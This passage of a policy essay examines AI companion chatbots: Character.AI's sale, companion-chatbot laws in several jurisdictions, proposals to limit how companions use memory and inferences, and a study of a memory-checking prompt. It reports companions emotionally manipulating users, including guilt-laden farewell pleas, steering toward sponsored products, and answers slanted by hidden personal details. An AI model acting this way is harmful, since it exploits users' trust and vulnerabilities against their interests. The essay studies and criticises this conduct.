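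According to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it has records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. If those records are good enough, they could identify models that never used the disputed chats, so an order about the sale may not have to treat all the models alike. The order would still probably not cover every copy of the models. Kentucky's complaint mentions an earlier agreement to license the company's language model to Google, and the announcement doesn't specify whether Disney's licence covers any models.

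### The same character under a new owner

Suppose Colin told a Character.AI character about his divorce and his mortgage in the spring. At most, he accepted that the company then running the service would have that information. By January, a firm that did not exist when he wrote those messages could own them. It might want to sell advertisements, raise subscription prices or train a different product, and it would not have to persuade him to confide in it first. Saubestre points out that months of detailed conversation can identify a person without a name, so removing Colin's would not protect him much.

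A buyer who runs the platform could pose a greater risk of manipulation than a data broker, although the company offers the distinction as reassurance. If a broker sold Colin's worries to a lender, he could still recognize the lender's advertisement as an advertisement. The platform's owner could use those worries in a conversation, and he might never notice that the character's instructions had changed, because it would keep its name, manner and memory of him. However, an operating company depends on users who can leave, and regulators in more than 40 states are watching it.

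Nobody has shown that Smirks and Pangs plans to do anything like this. It doesn't own the platform yet, and it has said it will keep the existing standards. The persuasion experiments also give some reason to doubt that the chats would give a new owner much more influence over users. If warmth and trust matter more than stored facts, the most influential part of the sale is the character that people already talk to for two hours a day. The buyer would still get that character even if the transfer of chats were limited.

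## Laws on companion chatbots and proposed limits on memory

Few laws would clearly prohibit a new owner of Character.AI from using what people had confided to its chatbots to influence them in new conversations. In any companion app, a message like Colin's about his divorce and mortgage can pass through six steps, and the laws written for AI or for companion chatbots cover some of these steps much better than others.

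| Step | EU AI Act | California's SB 243 | New York's companion law | China's measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot draws the story out of him | No specific rule | No rule | No rule | It must not coax out private information |
| The app infers that he is lonely | No rule for text chats | No rule | No rule | The company must act on signs of dependence and extreme emotion |
| The company stores its notes | No rule | No rule | No rule | Security measures, and a right to copy and delete chats |
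| The chatbot uses them in a reply | Ban on manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Self-harm, and sexual content for minors | Self-harm | Ban on emotional manipulation and on inducing dependence |
| The company uses them for advertising | Same ban | No rule | No rule | Same ban |
| It passes them to another firm | No rule | No rule | No rule | Needs clear consent or a legal exception |

The table leaves out general privacy law. In Europe, the GDPR covers the collection, storage and transfer of personal data in detail, as the Italian case against Replika showed.

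### Europe's threshold of significant harm

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, these bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The ban on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), has four elements:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
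3. The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose Colin's companion answers his goodbye with "You're leaving me alone tonight, after what she did to you?" and he stays for another 20 minutes. The first three elements may well be present, but losing 20 minutes is not significant harm. The case would be stronger if this happened every night until he was too tired to work, because the Act's preamble recognises that harm can accumulate. It would be stronger still if the companion talked him into a loan he couldn't repay.

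The second element requires only an effect, so a company can't defend itself just by showing that nobody there intended to distort users' behaviour. This helps when no one knows whether a manipulative farewell came from a designer or from the model's training. The third element is harder to prove, because a regulator would have to show that a particular decision, actual or likely, depended on the manipulation. The persuasion experiments needed thousands of participants to measure even an average effect.

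A second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a "specific socio-economic situation" to distort behaviour, according to a summary by EPR, a European network of disability service providers. The same threshold of significant harm applies. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the bans, heavy debt can count as such a situation, but loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely. If Colin's mortgage trouble became severe, the second ban might protect him from a companion that exploited it, but a companion that exploited his loneliness would have to fall under the first ban.

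The guidelines also cover general-purpose chatbots that may manipulate people, whose providers are expected to build in safeguards before release, such as technical limits and user controls. The guidelines are not binding (DLA Piper, 2025), but the Act is, and a company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission (2026) announced that its own enforcement powers and those of national authorities would start on 2 August 2026. No authority appears to have used either ban against a companion app yet.

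The Act's disclosure duty, in Article 50, started to apply on the same day. Providers must ensure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The law firm Stephenson Harwood lists avatars and companion devices among the systems covered, and says people must be told no later than their first interaction. The European Commission published guidelines on this duty in July, but they apply only once formally adopted, which was to follow when translations were ready, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

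Disclosure protects people from believing that a chatbot is human, but it does little for Colin, who has always known that it isn't. In the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, users described guilt, a sense of obligation, grief or distress even though they knew the companion was artificial.

### American laws about self-harm and reminders

California's law, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. Its main duties are:

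- to tell users that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person could be misled
- to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service
- to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images for minors, and against telling minors to engage in sexual conduct.

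From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The California Legislature's analysis of *SB 243* (2025) described the bill's purpose as addressing "emotional manipulation risks", particularly in how chatbots respond to self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The final text covers self-harm and suicidal thoughts much better than it covers emotional manipulation in general. An earlier version would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed those restrictions. The law doesn't prevent a companion chatbot from using a user's divorce to keep him talking if he is not suicidal.

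New York's law, in force since November 2025, applies only to systems that do all three of the following: retain information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Companies must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also tell users, at the start of a conversation and every three hours in a long one, that they are not talking to a human. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

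Memory is therefore part of New York's definition of a companion, but the law doesn't limit how companions use it. The definition could also exclude some risky products. A warm, pleading chatbot that keeps no memory from one day to the next would probably fall outside the law, although warmth had a much larger effect on attachment than memory did in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues.

Utah has gone further on advertising. Since May 2025 it has barred companies from using what people tell a *mental health chatbot* to decide whether to show them an ad, what to advertise or how to present it, except to promote the chatbot itself. If Colin talked about his divorce with a chatbot that reasonable people would take for a source of therapy, the company could not use what he said to choose or tailor ads for other products. The law would probably not cover a romantic companion chatbot.

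California may adopt more rules. A bill to amend SB 243 had passed the state Senate by January 2026, and in July an Assembly committee recommended it by 12 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots*. At the federal level, the FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots covers how companies use and share personal information from conversations. The inquiry imposes no rules itself, and the best-known American cases against companion companies, such as Kentucky's suit against Character.AI, rely heavily on older laws on consumer protection and defective products. Browning (2026), in *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, asks whether product liability might be the better solution, since courts could hold companies responsible for flawed designs and missing warnings without a special statute.

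### China regulates the relationship

China's measures on human-like interactive AI go furthest. Five government agencies published them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considered it unclear whether the draft covered only companions or nearly all chatbots. The final text excludes customer service, work assistants and similar tools, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

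Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through the measures article by article. Companies must not use emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' rights and interests. Their services must not aim to replace real social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. When someone asks to leave, the chatbot must stop promptly and may not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. This last rule covers the kind of farewell message that De Freitas and colleagues found in five of six companion apps, and it applies without proof of harm.

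The rule on flattery and dependence is uncertain because sources word it differently. In Latham & Watkins' English summary and City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026) of the full text, a company breaks the rule by excessively catering to users, inducing dependence *and* damaging their real relationships. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) has "or" instead of "and". Colin lives alone and has lost touch with most of his friends, so a companion could make him dependent without damaging any relationship he still has. Under the "and" wording, that might be legal.

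Under the measures, a company also needs a user's clear consent, or a legal exception, to give chats to a third party, and separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information in them. Users can copy and delete their chat histories, but the text does not clearly extend this to the notes that software infers from those histories. If Colin deleted his message about the divorce, the note "lonely in the evenings" might remain.

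Other duties require companies to learn more about their users. Companies must collect details of an emergency contact or guardian, notice extreme emotions, and intervene if someone faces a threat to life or a major financial loss. After two hours of continuous use, they must remind the user of the time. A company can hardly meet these duties without analysing intimate conversations, the same practice that worries people about companion apps.

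### What happened when the rules took effect

Three large Chinese chatbots, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, closed the features that let people talk to custom characters. Someone working in AI content safety told Southern Metropolis Daily (*AI情感陪伴新规施行在即*, 2026) that the companies had not yet completed the safety assessments the measures require. Sang Jitao, a professor interviewed for Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), connects the closures to the characters' long-term memory and fixed roles, which can make users feel they are talking to a real person. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, kept its companion business but moved it out of its main product, directing users to its separate companion app, Maoxiang.

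Some smaller apps also changed or disappeared, partly because journalists had tested them. Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) reports that the local regulator pressed EchoMe to leave the app stores after the newspaper found sexualised characters and a youth mode users could skip. MoMood suspended its service in May. Another app still offered sexualised characters after 15 July, including one described as a 16-year-old girl.

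This early enforcement mostly concerned sexual content, age checks and safety assessments. None of these reports describes a penalty for emotional manipulation or for using someone's memories against them. The fines are also small. They are no more than 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when someone's life or health has suffered, whereas Italy fined Luka €5 million. Fines matter less to a large company than the power to halt its service and the requirement that app stores check whether an app has completed its assessment.

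The closures also hurt some users. 凤凰网科技 carried a China Newsweek article about a woman whose boyfriend had died in a car accident in June. She cloned his voice on Doubao and gave the chatbot their shared memories. Four days after she finished, she learned that the feature would close, and felt that she had lost him again. Another user had been delighted when her companion suggested crayfish for lunch a week after she mentioned loving them. Doubao let people view and save their histories until 15 October, while Qwen cut off access on the day of closure.

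Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, contrasts the Chinese measures with American laws that leave the relationship to the user's own choice and intervene mainly over suicide and self-harm. Xin sees the Chinese approach as recognising users' vulnerability. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the measures define vulnerable groups too narrowly and want regulators to consider a person's mental state as well. Colin, at 46, is neither a minor nor elderly, so he would get none of the special protections however badly he was coping.

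### The case for protecting inferences

A company that obtains a user's data lawfully has met most of the requirements of privacy law. If it also discloses that its chatbot is artificial and responds properly to talk of suicide, it has met most of those in American companion laws too. Meeting these requirements does little to stop the company from using the data to influence the user, which is what critics fear most. The EU restricts such influence only above a high threshold of harm. China also restricts it, but the wording of its rules has not yet been tested.

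Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, argues in *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready* (2026) that privacy law falls short because it is built around data collection. He points out that a chatbot may infer from users' tone, hesitations and recurring themes that they are lonely, depressed or open to manipulation, without being told. He therefore wants regulators to ask whether a system drew a sensitive inference, whether it needed to, and whether it used the inference to shape the user's behaviour. He calls this "inference protection" and does not propose banning companions.

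In Colin's case, the test would apply to the note "lonely in the evenings". The app might be allowed to draw that inference so that it can suggest he ring a friend, but not so that it can time a subscription offer. Chesterman's proposal is attractive because it distinguishes between two uses of the same note, which a rule about collection can't do.

Existing law covers some inferences about people. California's privacy act counts an inference used to build a profile of someone as personal information, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation get the stricter protection for special category data. But these rules mainly give people rights over the inference as a piece of data, and don't settle whether a companion chatbot may act on it in conversation.

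### Objections to limiting the use of memory

Colin wants his companion to know about his divorce, and if he agrees to the use of that information, a regulator who forbids it is overriding his choice. The problem with this defence is that he agreed when he signed up, before he was divorced and before anyone could tell him what the software would infer. Asking him again each time would solve that problem, but it would ruin the conversation.

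Limits on inference can also conflict with safety. California and New York expect chatbots to respond to suicidal users, who may not use the word "suicide". A crisis protocol therefore relies on inferring a user's mental state, which a strict ban would forbid. Any rule would need an exception, and that exception could let a company store a good deal of data.

In the United States, free speech protections may be the largest obstacle to such limits. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of data on doctors' prescribing habits for drug marketing. Vermont had worried that the data made sales visits too effective, but the Court held that the state could not restrict speech for being persuasive. A law that barred a chatbot from using Colin's divorce to persuade him would face a similar challenge. The cases differ, since Vermont's law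 singled out marketers and the doctors had not confided in anyone. Courts also have not decided how far chatbot output counts as protected speech. In 2025, the judge in the Garcia case declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that early stage, and the case later settled.

Vague definitions are a practical problem everywhere. Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law in Beijing, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the hardest part of China's measures is that it is unclear when a company has to intervene. No numerical threshold separates a devoted user from a dependent one. A cautious company may therefore make its chatbot cold or, as happened in July, close the feature.

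Another objection is that knowing about a person added very little to persuasion in the largest experiments. If that also holds for companions, inference protection would protect people's privacy more than their judgement. Chesterman expects companions to know how people might be persuaded, and wants governments to act "before the evidence arrives too late". Nobody has tested how months of real confidences affect persuasion, so inference protection is still worth considering, though its benefits may be modest.

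### Memory that users can see, and memory that keeps quiet

The simplest of several proposed product changes is a memory that users can inspect, correct and delete. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend user-controlled memory, portable data, and technical and emotional support for people who want to leave. Deletion also limits what hackers can steal. Browning reports that Muah.ai, a companion platform, disclosed in October 2024 that a hacker had stolen a huge database of users' conversations, many of them sexually explicit. But users need deletion to actually remove the data, and tests by Bogen's team found that some products merely stopped mentioning information they had supposedly deleted.

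Users can find a companion's use of a memory unwelcome even when the memory is accurate. Guo and colleagues interviewed 14 users of companions and virtual characters for their October 2026 study. One was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked whether she was okay, because she had been low two days before. Another wanted an iced drink, and her companion reminded her not to have anything cold. One participant wanted to be asked before a companion used a memory, while others stressed the importance of being able to inspect, change or delete what it kept.

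From the interviews the team wrote Reconsider, a set of instructions that makes a model check each memory before using it. Applied to the note about Colin's mortgage when he asks about the motorbike, the five checks would be:

1. **Validity.** Is the note about Colin, and is it still true?
2. **Permission.** Has he asked the companion not to raise the subject?
3. **Added value.** Would the answer be worse without it?
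4. **Timing.** Is there a reason to use it now?
5. **Scope.** Does it support the conclusion? A worry in the spring doesn't make him bad with money.

The model then ignores the note, uses it in the answer without saying so, mentions it, or asks first without revealing what it contains.

Guo and colleagues tested this on 80 invented situations. Five models answered each one twice, once with Reconsider and once with brief ordinary instructions, and two other models judged the 400 unlabeled pairs of replies. GPT-6 Pro rated the Reconsider reply better in 146 pairs and the ordinary reply better in 85, with the rest tied, a net gain of (146 − 85) / 400, or about 15 percentage points. Claude Fable 5.1 rated the Reconsider reply better in 203 pairs and the ordinary reply better in 112, a net gain of 23 points.

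The two judges agreed on only 220 of the 400 pairs, and the results for the GPT and Claude models were too uncertain to show an improvement. DeepSeek gained the most on average, by 41 points according to GPT-6 Pro and 35 according to Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 gave Gemini a slightly larger gain of 39. But Reconsider also contains general advice on conversation. When the team compared it with a version that kept this advice but dropped the rules about memory, DeepSeek's gain over that version was only 10 and 9 points. So most of the improvement in DeepSeek, the clearest case, probably came from the general advice.

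Holding back remembered details sometimes made replies worse. One user was sleeping badly because of "that thing" and had two known sources of stress, a delayed project and a lease renewal. With Reconsider, Grok did not guess what the user meant and mentioned neither. Both judges preferred the ordinary reply, which offered the two as possibilities.

No human users rated the replies, and the study did not measure manipulation, flattery or dependence. Reconsider is also only a request to the model, and the whole history remains in the prompt. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that real exclusion would require software that removes forbidden items before they reach the model. This limitation matters most when personal details influence answers without being mentioned. Wang and colleagues had already found that a model can largely stop mentioning such details and still slant its answers towards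 them.

### Advertising and loyalty

A rule that keeps memory away from advertising is easier to enforce than one that depends on what a sentence means, because an auditor can check whether an advertising system has access to a memory store. Utah's law already requires a version of this separation for mental health chatbots, and one proposal for the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act would restrict advertising on any AI product used for emotional or therapeutic purposes. But separating memory from advertising would not prevent all commercial steering. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, chatbots steered readers to sponsored books without any stored profile, so a company would also have to keep sales talk out of the chatbot's replies.

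A duty of loyalty would cover more cases. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued since the 2010s that companies holding people's sensitive data should owe them duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. In 2021, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a duty not to use people's data, or design products, in ways that conflict with their best interests. Under such a rule, a court would ask whether the company had used Colin's trust against him, regardless of whether he had consented, whether the information in the note was stated or inferred, or whether the harm was significant. The duty could also cover pleas to stay that used no memory, which the evidence from farewell messages suggests are at least as important as those that do.

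Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Jack Balkin's proposal that online companies owe fiduciary duties to their users in 2019, partly because directors already owe duties to shareholders, and a company that makes money from users' attention can't easily serve both groups. Subscription apps have a milder form of this conflict, since a company like Luka earns more the longer its subscribers stay. Someone would also have to decide what a user's best interests are. Courts can judge a disloyal doctor against the settled standards of the profession, but no such standards exist for a companion chatbot that advises a user to avoid motorbikes, ring his sister or talk for another hour.
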